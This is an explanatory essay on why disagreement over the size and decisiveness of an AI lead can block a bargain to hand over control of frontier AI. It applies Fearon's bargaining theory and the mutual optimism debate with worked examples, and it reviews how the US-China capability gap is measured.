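# How disagreement over the decisiveness of an AI lead can block a handoff of control

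## What a handoff bargain is and why a deal should be possible

In AI governance, a handoff is a transfer of some or all control over frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. The leader, which is the company or country with the most capable AI, transfers this control to another lab, a state or an international body. A laggard is a rival that is behind the leader and whose consent or restraint the deal needs. A laggard that dislikes the terms can keep racing, so the two have to bargain.

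One reason such a bargain can fail is that the sides disagree about the lead. A leader that expects to win outright will want a lot in return for stepping back. A laggard may refuse those terms because it thinks it is only six months behind and that six months will make little difference to the outcome. Part of the disagreement is about the capability gap, which is how much more the leader's best AI can do than the laggard's, including unreleased systems. The rest is about decisiveness, which is how much a given gap raises the leader's chance of prevailing if there is no deal.

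### What changes hands

The simplest handoff is from one lab to another. A company some months ahead folds its frontier project into a joint venture with its nearest rival. In return, the leader gets a large stake and the rival stops training its own models. In a handoff from a lab to a state, a government gains the power to decide whether the lab may train or release its next system. The lab would want compensation, help against theft and, probably most of all, the same rule for its domestic competitors. A state can also hand control to an international body, as the United States offered to do with atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946. For AI, that might mean putting the largest data centres under an agency in which rival states have votes, while those states wind down their own programmes and let inspectors in.

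"Control" covers several assets that behave differently in a trade. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. The leader can send the weights quickly but cannot take them back, and the recipient cannot easily confirm that the leader deleted its own copy. Computing power is physical, so the side that hands over chips no longer has them, and an owner can give up a tenth of its data centres as easily as all of them. Transferring the right to decide on training and release leaves hardware and staff where they are, so that right is worth only as much as the holder's means of enforcing it. Votes in a governing body can split authority in almost any proportion, and the rules can give a veto to any party that insists on one.

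Whatever form the bargain takes, the leader gives up some profit and its chance of prevailing alone. In return it gets a guaranteed share, time to work on safety, and less reason to fear what a desperate rival might do. The laggard gives up its chance of catching up, and usually the right to try, in exchange for a say over systems that someone might otherwise use against it.

Each side weighs these terms against its fallback, which is what it expects to get if the talks fail and the race goes on. Racing is expensive, but people in the industry worry more about safety. Amodei (2026), head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a race to the bottom would worsen the risks of misuse, economic disruption and loss of control over AI systems. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies described the pressure on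 every company and country not to slow down alone. The fallback can also include hostile acts. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants the United States to pause and seek a slowdown agreement with China. If China proves set on racing regardless, Lifland wants the United States to resume as slowly as it can without losing, while working to slow China down. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, sees a self-interested case for a state to start a war before its adversary reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

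### Fearon's puzzle

With such a bad fallback, we would expect the sides to find a better deal. The standard explanation of why they might not comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) started from the observation that both sides always lose something by fighting, so both would have been better off reaching the same outcome without it. Since they also know this beforehand, he asked what stops them from settling.

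Many familiar explanations of war leave out why states would accept the losses of a fight when they could divide the stakes instead. No world government prevents states from using force, but that doesn't explain why they would choose to fight. Each side may expect to gain more from war than it loses, but both could still do better with a deal. In Fearon's illustration, two people can fight over $100 at even odds, and fighting costs each of them $20. Each can expect $30 on average from fighting, so both should prefer any split that gives each of them between roughly $31 and $69. The cost of fighting creates this range of acceptable deals, the terms that both sides prefer to their fallbacks.

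The result rests on a few assumptions that may not all hold for AI. One, which seems safe, is that each side has some true probability of winning, even if neither knows it. Another is that the parties do not enjoy gambling at these stakes. Fearon finds this plausible for heads of state, who generally want to keep their territory and power. It is less obvious for a company, whose shareholders can lose only what they invested but could gain an enormous amount.

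The remaining assumption is that the parties can divide the prize. Fearon mostly doubts that indivisible prizes cause wars, because states can add money or other issues to a deal, or even draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to allocate construction contracts without fighting. When a prize can't be divided, the reason tends to be political. In 1870, for example, nobody suggested that the rival candidates for the Spanish throne take turns. Control over AI looks easier to divide than a throne because the parties can trade votes, computing power and money, though domestic politics could rule out many of the possible splits.

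### Two ways for the deal to fail

Fearon gives two main explanations for why bargaining fails. One is private information, which one side has and the other lacks, combined with reasons to misstate it. Those reasons are essential to the explanation, because otherwise both sides could gain by sharing what they know. Rational parties with the same facts should arrive at the same odds, and a party that knows its rival has secrets should distrust its own estimate. They hold back because each wants good terms, which is a reason to exaggerate its strength, and because revealing a capability can make it less useful. In Fearon's model, an announcement that requires no sacrifice changes nothing, since a state would say whatever got it the better offer, and its rival knows that.

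Fearon's example for military strength is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win and refused any real compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own army had improved. Telling Russia this would not have helped, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast and explaining how Japan meant to win would have spoiled the plan. Delaney points out a similar problem with AI. Satellites can help to estimate the size of a data centre, but it is much harder to tell from outside what the systems running there can do.

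Even without secrets, analysts with the same facts can reach different conclusions because relative power is hard to judge. Fearon classes this as bounded rationality, outside the strict theory, but suspects that it may cause more disputes about relative power than secrets do. If secrets were the main cause, leaders should lower their estimates of their own chances of victory when an opponent refuses to back down, but Fearon knew of no clear case in which they had. This matters for AI because nobody has seen what a large AI lead is worth. Even if the leader disclosed all its capabilities, the two sides could still disagree widely about what those capabilities would win.

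The other explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot be relied on to keep it once power has shifted. This can happen even when both sides have the same information and agree on every estimate. Suppose that a rising state offers generous terms today, but both sides know that in a few years it will be strong enough to demand better ones, and no court can hold it to the deal. If the declining state expects to lose enough strength compared with its losses from fighting, it does better to attack now. In Fearon's account, it attacks to avoid the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it does not fear a future invasion. Honestly sharing data would resolve a dispute over the size of a lead, but it would not solve the commitment problem. That requires something that penalizes breaking the deal or makes breaking it impossible.

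### How a handoff differs from the wars in the theory

The object traded in a handoff is itself a source of power, unlike many of the things states often fight over, so handing it over changes the next round of bargaining. Fearon discusses this problem in terms of strategic territory. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. Finland refused, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. A leader that sends its weights to a laggard has to worry that the laggard will likewise use them to press for more.

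Two further points in Fearon's analysis make the comparison less gloomy. The trap arises only if even the smallest possible transfer causes a sudden large change in strength. If the parties can trade in small pieces and keep adjusting, they can still settle peacefully. This favours bargaining over computing power and votes, which can move a little at a time, rather than weights, which mostly cannot. A rising state may also want to give away some of its new strength, because this removes a rival's motive to attack while the rival still can. European powers in the age of balance-of-power diplomacy sometimes allowed one another compensating gains for this reason. This motive is about as close as the theory comes to explaining why a leader would want a handoff.

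The fallback if no deal is reached also differs from the basic model, in which war has a winner who then gets its way. An AI race might end in a catastrophe that leaves no winner, and that shared danger ought to make more deals acceptable to both sides. But it does so only as far as they believe in it, whereas the parties to an ordinary war at least agree that fighting is destructive. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China allows, and concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. On Lifland's reading, Amodei thinks that good choices at home could be enough. Someone who holds that view has a better fallback and less need of a deal.

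The lack of an enforcer is also a matter of degree. Two labs in one country can sign a contract and go to court over it, which two governments cannot do. But a lab that had pulled far enough ahead might be able to ignore a court order, depending on how much power AI could give its owner.

The extreme case is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". A lead this large would let its holder prevail over all rivals whatever they did. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that whether an advantage is decisive depends on the period, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so now. It also notes that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it.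 Smaller leads can still improve the holder's odds, so decisiveness comes in degrees.

If a decisive lead is possible, the commitment problem becomes severe, because nobody could hold the winner to its earlier promises. Delaney thinks a country that alone develops superintelligence would have a more than 50 per cent chance of gaining such a lead. A reader who had spent some time on the question replied that the chance was below 10 per cent, mainly because reliably disabling a rival's nuclear forces would be so hard. Neither was bargaining or had an obvious reason to bluff.

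### Where things stand in late 2026

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the White House's claim that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence". President Trump prefers that name for AI in general, so it doesn't necessarily mean the dialogue will cover superintelligence in the usual sense. Xinhua, China's official news agency, kept to "artificial intelligence" in *Urgent* (2026).

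Talks between the United States and China have produced little so far. Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries expected to exchange practices for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The plan included no commitment to slow development (ChinaTechNews, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Two days before the summit, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

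According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on "minimum guardrails" at the summit, and Trump said afterwards that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the two also agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, and added that American labs needed to keep their lead. Three days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. None of these measures moves control of a model or a data centre from one side to the other.

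The labs' own proposals also involve restraint. On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarised the plan as one in which labs would agree on the limits and have safeguards in place before each step up. At the same time, Amodei published principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists among them audits, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Those evaluators would see much of what a leader now keeps private, but the lab would still own its models.

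## How differing estimates remove every acceptable deal

In the $100 example, both sides put the odds at fifty-fifty. Fearon also considered what happens if each side is sure it will win. Each then expects $80 from a fight and will accept no less, so no split of the $100 can satisfy both. Disagreements over an AI lead will usually be milder, so it helps to know how much the two sides can disagree and still reach a deal.

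### The condition for a deal

Suppose control of frontier AI is worth 100 to whoever wins the race. Under a deal, the leader keeps a share x and the laggard gets the rest. Both sides care only about what they get on average. Costs are in the same units as the prize, so a cost of 10 is a tenth of the value of winning.

The leader has its own estimate of its chance of winning, p. A 75 per cent chance at a prize of 100 is worth 75, so racing brings the leader p on average, less its cost of racing, c. Its fallback is p − c, and it accepts any share at least that large:

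x ≥ p − c

The laggard has a separate estimate of the leader's chance, r. It expects to get 100 − r from racing, less its own cost, d. Since a deal leaves it with 100 − x, it accepts if 100 − x is at least 100 − r − d, which simplifies to:

x ≤ r + d

A share that suits both sides exists only if p − c is no larger than r + d, or in other words:

p − r ≤ c + d

The two estimates of the leader's chance can differ by no more than the two costs of racing added together.

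If both sides put the leader's chance of winning at 75 per cent and racing would do each of them harm worth 10 points, the leader accepts a share of 65 or more and the laggard concedes up to 85. The range is 20 points wide, equal to their combined harm from racing. Each point by which the leader's estimate exceeds the laggard's narrows the range by one point. If the leader thinks its chance is 80 per cent and the laggard thinks it is 65, only shares between 70 and 75 remain.

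Now suppose the leader puts its chance at 90 per cent while the laggard puts the leader's chance at 60. The leader wants at least 80, and the laggard concedes at most 70. Even a skilled mediator could not find a deal, because the two fallbacks (80 for the leader and 30 for the laggard) add up to 110 and there is only 100 to share.

This is a case of mutual optimism, in which the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 100 per cent. Here they add up to 130, even though the laggard thinks it will probably lose. Mutual optimism doesn't always prevent a deal. When the leader put its chance at 80 per cent and the laggard put the leader's chance at 65, the total was 115, and the costs of racing were still large enough to cover the difference. Errors in the other direction don't prevent a deal. A leader that put its own chance at 60 per cent would settle for 50, and a laggard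 that put the leader's chance at 90 would concede everything.

The costs matter as much as the estimates. Fearon defines costs relative to the stakes, so two sides that see little to gain from winning have high costs even if a fight would do little damage. A more valuable prize lowers these relative costs, which is a problem for AI. If both sides came to think the prize was ten times as valuable while the bill for chips and electricity stayed the same, each side's cost of racing would fall from 10 to 1. A disagreement of three percentage points would then be enough to block a deal.

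A very large lead can have a similar effect. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to conflict between AI systems and humanity. It leaves out AI that is dramatically stronger than humans because the losses from conflict shrink as the disparity in power grows. A leader that was certain its lead was decisive, and thought it would lose nothing by using it, would accept no less than the full 100.

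Fear of a catastrophe can make a deal possible again. Suppose both sides think that a race has a 20 per cent chance of ending in a disaster that leaves nothing for either, and that a deal would remove this risk. In the example with estimates of 90 and 60, the leader's fallback drops from 80 to 62 (four-fifths of 90, minus 10) and the laggard's drops from 30 to 22. Any share for the leader between 62 and 78 now suits both, although they still disagree about the odds as much as before. A shared belief in a risk of about 8 per cent would be just enough to allow a deal. But if only the laggard believes in the danger, the leader still wants 80 and the laggard concedes no more than 78, so they cannot agree.

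### When only the leader knows its strength

The argument so far assumes that both sides stick to their estimates. But a sensible laggard knows that the leader has unreleased systems and would wonder what those systems can do. *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, by Slantchev and Tarar, uses a simple model of this kind of situation, in which one side knows its own strength and receives a single final offer from the other.

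Suppose the costs are the same as before and the leader is either strong, with a 90 per cent chance of winning, or weak, with a 60 per cent chance. A strong leader's fallback is 80 and a weak leader's is 50. The laggard doesn't know which kind it faces. It proposes a share for the leader, and if the leader refuses, the race goes on.

It makes sense for the laggard to offer only 80 or 50, because anything in between would give more to a weak leader without winning over a strong one. Any leader would accept 80, which leaves the laggard with a certain 20. An offer of 50 lets the laggard keep 50 if the leader is weak, but a strong leader would refuse it and race. The laggard would then get nothing on average, because its 10 per cent chance of winning is worth only as much as what it loses by racing.

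Let s be the probability the laggard assigns to the leader being strong. On average, the low offer is worth 50 × (1 − s) to the laggard and the high offer is worth 20, so the low offer is better whenever s is below 60 per cent. In Slantchev and Tarar's general formula, the threshold is the difference between a strong and a weak leader's chances of winning, divided by the sum of that difference and the total costs. Here that is 30/50, or 60 per cent.

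At a probability of 50 per cent, for example, the low offer brings the laggard 25 on average, five points more than the safe offer, but carries an even chance of a race. The talks are most likely to fail when the laggard suspects that the leader is strong but is not quite convinced enough to offer 80. Just below that threshold, the leader would refuse nearly three in five low offers. Once the probability passes the threshold, the laggard offers 80 and the talks always succeed.

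A deal exists whether the leader is strong or weak. Both sides would accept any share for the leader between 80 and 100 if the laggard knew the leader was strong, and any share between 50 and 70 if it knew the leader was weak. The two ranges don't overlap, so the laggard has to guess. Announcing its strength wouldn't help a strong leader, because a weak one would make the same claim to get 80 instead of 50. The laggard would choose differently if it saw evidence that a weak leader couldn't produce.

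### Can rational sides both be optimistic?

The idea that mutual optimism causes wars goes back at least to the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue that mutual optimism cannot cause war if both sides are rational.

A dice game illustrates the argument. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. They can then bet on who rolled higher, but only if both agree, in which case each pays a small fee. Against a random roll, Alice would have the better odds with a 4, 5 or 6. Bob reasons the same way, so if he agrees to bet he must have at least a 4, and Alice's 4 can at best tie. Both should therefore bet only on a 5 or 6. But then a 5 can only tie or lose, so both should bet only on a 6. Two players with 6s would tie and lose their fees, so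 Alice and Bob never bet, whatever they roll.

Fey and Ramsay prove a general version for countries. Across all the situations in which both sides would choose to fight, their average chances of winning add up to 100 per cent, and so do their average shares under a settlement. Because fighting also causes losses, they can't both do better on average by fighting than by settling, so at least one of them should have settled. The proof assumes the two sides held the same beliefs before either received its private information. It still works if leaders make certain mistakes, such as ignoring bad news.

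If this applied to AI, the leader and the laggard in the first example couldn't keep their estimates at 90 and 60 for long. The laggard would take the leader's demand for 80 as a sign of impressive results in the leader's labs and raise its estimate. The leader would take the laggard's refusal as a sign that the laggard had results of its own, and lower its estimate.

Slantchev and Tarar criticize the assumption that a war needs the consent of both sides. In the 2007 model, either side can get the settlement by choosing to negotiate, even if its rival would rather fight. They give an example in which each side would get 25 out of 100 from a war, while the settlement gives one side 80 and the other 20. The second side prefers war but can't have one, because the first chooses to negotiate. Neither side has private information in this example, so learning can't explain why there is no war. The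 objection seems even stronger for AI, where the race is already under way and either side can continue its training runs even if the other agrees to talk.

The sides would learn less from each other than dice players do. Someone willing to bet on a die probably has a high roll, since bluffing with a low one would only lose money. But in a crisis, a weak side has a reason to seem eager to fight, because its rival might give in. A leader that threatens to keep racing may have an extraordinary model in its lab, or it may have an ordinary one and want a better offer.

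Fey and Ramsay also object to models with a final offer. Once the leader has refused 50, the laggard knows the leader is strong and would gladly offer 80 to avoid a race that is worth nothing to it, but the model's rules prevent a second offer. Slantchev and Tarar reply that a side that could always prolong the talks, and so postpone the fight forever, would never have to concede anything. They add that with more than two levels of strength, a refusal may leave plenty of doubt about how strong the opponent is. In their three-level example, a side whose lowest offer had failed would, given another try, make a second offer that was still too low for the strongest opponent. The objection has a more basic problem in the strong-or-weak example, because weak leaders would also refuse 50 if doing so reliably produced an offer of 80.

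Fey and Ramsay (2011) answer these criticisms in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*. They let either side start a war alone and still reject mutual optimism as the explanation. Part of their case is that Slantchev and Tarar make the link between optimism and war true by definition when they call the side making the offer optimistic if it is confident enough to make the low offer. Fey and Ramsay also doubt that the other side can be optimistic when it knows the true odds. They define mutual optimism in bargaining as a situation where no deal is acceptable to both sides, given what each privately knows. Under this definition, mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war. They compare this to an office shared by two students, where the light is sometimes on when only one is there, so it doesn't take both to turn it on.

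The strong-or-weak example supports their first point. A laggard that thinks the leader is 50 per cent likely to be strong puts the leader's average chance of winning at 75 per cent, while a strong leader puts its own chance at 90 per cent. The difference of 15 is less than the combined costs of 20, so a deal exists that both sides would accept by their own estimates. The laggard still offers 50, and the talks fail. One side's secret and the other side's wish for a better bargain are enough to prevent a deal.

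Neither pair of researchers denies that secrets can cause a fight. Their dispute does suggest some caution about the condition p − r ≤ c + d, because the condition describes the sides' estimates at one moment. Those estimates may change as each side watches the other, so a range of acceptable deals could open where there was none before. They will change less if each side attributes the other's stubbornness to poor judgement rather than to secret information.

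### What no bargaining procedure can fix

Less crude ways of negotiating might work better than a single final offer. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay ask what the sides could achieve under any bargaining rules, including long exchanges of offers, mediation and arbitration. They require only that either side can reject a settlement and fight, and that no value is lost in a settlement.

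Checking every procedure one by one would be impossible, so the proof relies on a result from economics called the revelation principle. Whatever the rules are, each side's behaviour depends on what it privately knows. An agent could ask both sides what they privately know and then play the original game for them, exactly as they would have played it. Neither side would gain by lying to the agent, since it already does what they would have done. Every procedure therefore has a counterpart in which both sides report honestly and get the same results, so if no honest-reporting scheme can guarantee peace, no procedure can.

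If some procedure always produced a deal in the example of the strong or weak leader, both types of leader would have to get the same share on average, because otherwise the type with the smaller share would imitate the other. The strong leader won't accept less than 80, so the weak one would also get at least 80, leaving the laggard with 20 or less. The laggard can expect 30 from racing against a weak leader and nothing from racing against a strong one. If it thinks the leader is less than one-third likely to be strong, it expects more than 20 from racing and won't agree, so no procedure can guarantee a deal.

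| Laggard's probability of a strong leader | Average result of offering 50 | Result of offering 80 | Chance that the talks fail after the better offer | Can any procedure guarantee a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 20 | 20% | No |
| 50% | 25 | 20 | 50% | Yes |
| 70% | 15 | 20 | 0% | Yes |

At 50 per cent, the laggard would gamble if it could make a final offer, but an arbitrator could prevent the race by proposing 80 to both sides. The laggard would accept because it expects only 15 from racing. At 20 per cent, it expects 24, so the same proposal fails. If the laggard makes a final offer, however, the talks are much more likely to succeed at 20 per cent than at 50. The result is about whether a procedure can guarantee success, and one that can't may still work most of the time.

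When both sides have private information about their strength, Fey and Ramsay's general condition is much like the condition for a deal. A procedure that always avoids a fight exists only if the strongest possible leader and the strongest possible laggard would give estimates of the leader's chance that differ by no more than the summed costs. Suppose private information could bring a leader's estimate to 90 percent and a laggard's to 60, and racing would cost each side 10 points. The 30-point gap exceeds the combined cost of 20, so some risk of failure would remain however well they designed the talks.

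An outsider could remove that risk by subsidizing the deal. At a probability of 20 per cent, the strong leader's 80 and the laggard's 24 add up to 104, so an outside payment of 4 would cover the shortfall. With estimates of 90 and 60, the payment would have to be 10. Fey and Ramsay point out that when the losses from fighting are small, the subsidy needed can approach the value of the whole prize. If the prize is control over frontier AI, even a tenth of its value might be more than anyone could pay.

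Secrets about costs are easier to handle than secrets about strength. Suppose both sides agree that the leader has a 75 per cent chance of winning a race, but the laggard doesn't know how much the race would cost the leader. Talks could still fail because, as Fearon pointed out against Blainey, a side making an offer may gamble that its rival has high costs, even if the two agree about relative strength. But an arbitrator could propose a split of 75 for the leader and 25 for the laggard. Both would prefer this to racing, which would give them the same shares on average, minus whatever the race would cost them. Fey and Ramsay show that when the only secrets are about costs, some procedure can always keep the peace.

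This solution isn't available when the leader's secret is its strength, because that secret also changes the laggard's prospects. If the odds are known, the laggard's fallback is the same whether racing would hurt the leader a little or a lot. If the leader's strength is secret, the laggard's fallback is much worse against a strong leader than against a weak one, and an arbitrator has no agreed odds to match. Fey and Ramsay give an example of each kind of secret. In the 1930s, British officials knew a fair amount about German armaments but were unsure how far Hitler would go to get the territory he wanted. Before the 1973 war, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself, but they didn't know how well its army would respond to a surprise attack on two fronts. An unreleased AI system is closer to the 1973 case, because what it hides is mostly the leader's strength.

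Under either kind of secret, if a procedure never leads to a fight, the average share it gives each side can't depend on what that side privately knows. A strong leader therefore can't get better terms than a weak one unless it accepts some risk of a race. A lab or government that has spent heavily to get ahead may find it hard to give up those better terms.

### What if the winner takes everything?

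The calculations so far let the sides choose any share between 0 and 100. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) doubt that this describes races for powerful new technologies well. They think the winner could gain so much power, so suddenly, that it makes little sense to treat the outcome as bargaining over shares. As an example of this view, they cite Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.

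If the only possible shares are 0 and 100, the range of deals acceptable to both sides may include neither. When both sides put the leader's chance of winning at 75 per cent and racing would cost each of them 10, they would accept any share for the leader from 65 to 85, but neither would give up everything. The laggard would concede the whole prize only if it thought the leader's chance was at least 90 per cent, since its own chance would then be worth no more than the cost of racing.

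Side payments would make a deal possible. In the same example, the leader could keep full control and pay the laggard anything from 15 to 35. Fearon mentions that the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and that in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it, though the war happened anyway. Fearon also notes that princes traded land quite freely before the age of nationalism and that later leaders found this much harder. A government that sold its place in the AI race would have to believe that money would still protect it once its rival had full control.

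Votes can also divide control, but not under simple majority rule, which would give all the power to whichever of the two parties held 51 per cent of the votes. To give the laggard a real share, the rules would have to require its consent for some decisions, such as training a larger system or using one for military purposes, and leave others to the leader. The parties could then adjust the split by changing which decisions need the laggard's consent.

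The sides could also draw lots for full control. If both put the leader's chance of winning a race at 75 per cent, both would prefer a draw with the same odds, because the draw costs nothing. The commitment problem would remain, since the loser would still have its data centres and researchers. A draw also wouldn't settle a disagreement about the odds. If the leader put its chance of winning at 90 per cent and the laggard put it at 60, the leader would insist on at least an 80 per cent chance in the draw and the laggard would agree to no more than 70.

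This disagreement matters more when losing is worse. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume in their model that the loser gets something if the winner deploys the technology safely. The amount depends on what they call enmity, which is how much a side loses when its rival wins instead. The loser gets nothing only if enmity is total. Suppose each side values its own victory at 100 and a safe victory by the other at 60. Winning then adds only 40, and a disagreement of 30 percentage points is worth 12, which is less than the combined cost of racing. The leader, who still puts its chance of winning the race at 90 per cent, would accept a draw that gave it at least a 65 per cent chance. The laggard, who still puts the leader's chance at 60 per cent, would agree to give the leader up to 85. Two labs that wouldn't much mind each other's success could therefore reach a deal despite a disagreement that would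 keep bitter rivals racing.

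## Why the sides measure the capability gap differently

The estimates of 90 and 60 per cent in these examples depend partly on how far ahead each side thinks the leader is. The lead is hard to measure even for models that anyone can test. In the spring of 2026, one Chinese model was estimated to be either two or eight months behind the American frontier, depending on who chose the tests.

### What each side can see

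Released models are the easiest to compare because a rival can usually buy access and run its own tests. If the developer publishes the weights, outsiders can also run the model on their own hardware. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI systems for the US government, did this with a leading Chinese model.

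Nearly all the leading Chinese models have public weights, while the leading American ones are closed, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. American testers can therefore examine a Chinese model from the inside, but a Chinese lab can only send questions to an American one, and sometimes can't do even that. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, says that Chinese labs now seem to be keeping their best models private too.

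A rival can photograph data centres from space and read the production plans that chipmakers publish. Anthropic cites an analysis of such plans which found that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But an American official can't learn from these plans how many foreign chips Chinese labs have smuggled in. A count of chips also doesn't show how many train new models and how many serve customers.

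Published papers reveal some of a rival's methods, though usually not the most valuable ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable models with downloadable weights and found that none came with its full data recipe. Outsiders can measure what such a model does without learning how to make the next one. A side can learn some of the rest from spies or from researchers who leave the rival to work for it, and the rival may not know how much has leaked.

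Neither side can see the other's unreleased models, most of its training methods, or how much its AI speeds up its research. Even the rival may be unsure of that speedup. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure, even in public models.

### Current estimates

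Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure the Chinese lag, its researchers took the best Chinese model available on each day since 2023 and found when the best American model had last scored no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

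Those data end in December 2025. A more recent Epoch analysis, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), compares open-weight models with closed ones, which is a reasonable substitute because many leading Chinese models are open. It estimates a four-month lag for January to May 2026, up from the previous estimate of three months in October 2025. The comparison leaves out closed Chinese models, so it could overstate China's lag.

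*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figure, based on a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

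Even the 93 days depend on when the clock stops. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot had unveiled the model on 23 October, and counting to that date gives a lag of 52 days. A laggard could therefore honestly quote 52 days, and a leader could just as honestly quote 93.

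The US government estimates a longer gap. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks that covered hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It assumed that each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and that the model's chance of answering correctly is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 per cent. Fitting this formula to all the results gives each model a single ability score that accounts for some tests being much harder than others.

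DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and the best American model in the comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. Every 200 points on this scale triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which was then eight months old. In DeepSeek's own report, the model was roughly level with American models released two months earlier.

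The choice of tests explains much of the difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent on a university mathematics contest. A test that both models have nearly mastered can't show how far apart they are. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

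Developers also can't train on the questions in private tests, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were eight to ten months behind on private tests but only four to six on public ones. CAISI also committed to its set of tests before seeing the results. All this suggests that the longer estimate was closer to the truth for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But DeepSeek may not be persuaded, because it can't inspect PortBench and because NIST describes CAISI as part of its effort to advance American leadership in AI.

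### One rivalry, several gaps

The gap also differs widely between abilities, which a single figure doesn't show. In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The newsletter Interconnects judged that the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from six to nine. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5, then the strongest American model on the Artificial Analysis index, on 12 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results.

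Kimi K3 was further behind in hacking. That month, British and American government testers published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that the model scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. A company that sells coding assistants might have concluded that Moonshot had nearly caught up, while a defence ministry might have seen a comfortable American lead. Both conclusions soon became less reliable, since Franzen lists software security among the strengths of the model that Moonshot unveiled in October.

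The gap measured on long tasks that a model must carry out by itself is closer to the gap in the composite indices. Mozilla used data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Open models trailed closed ones by about 4.4 months.

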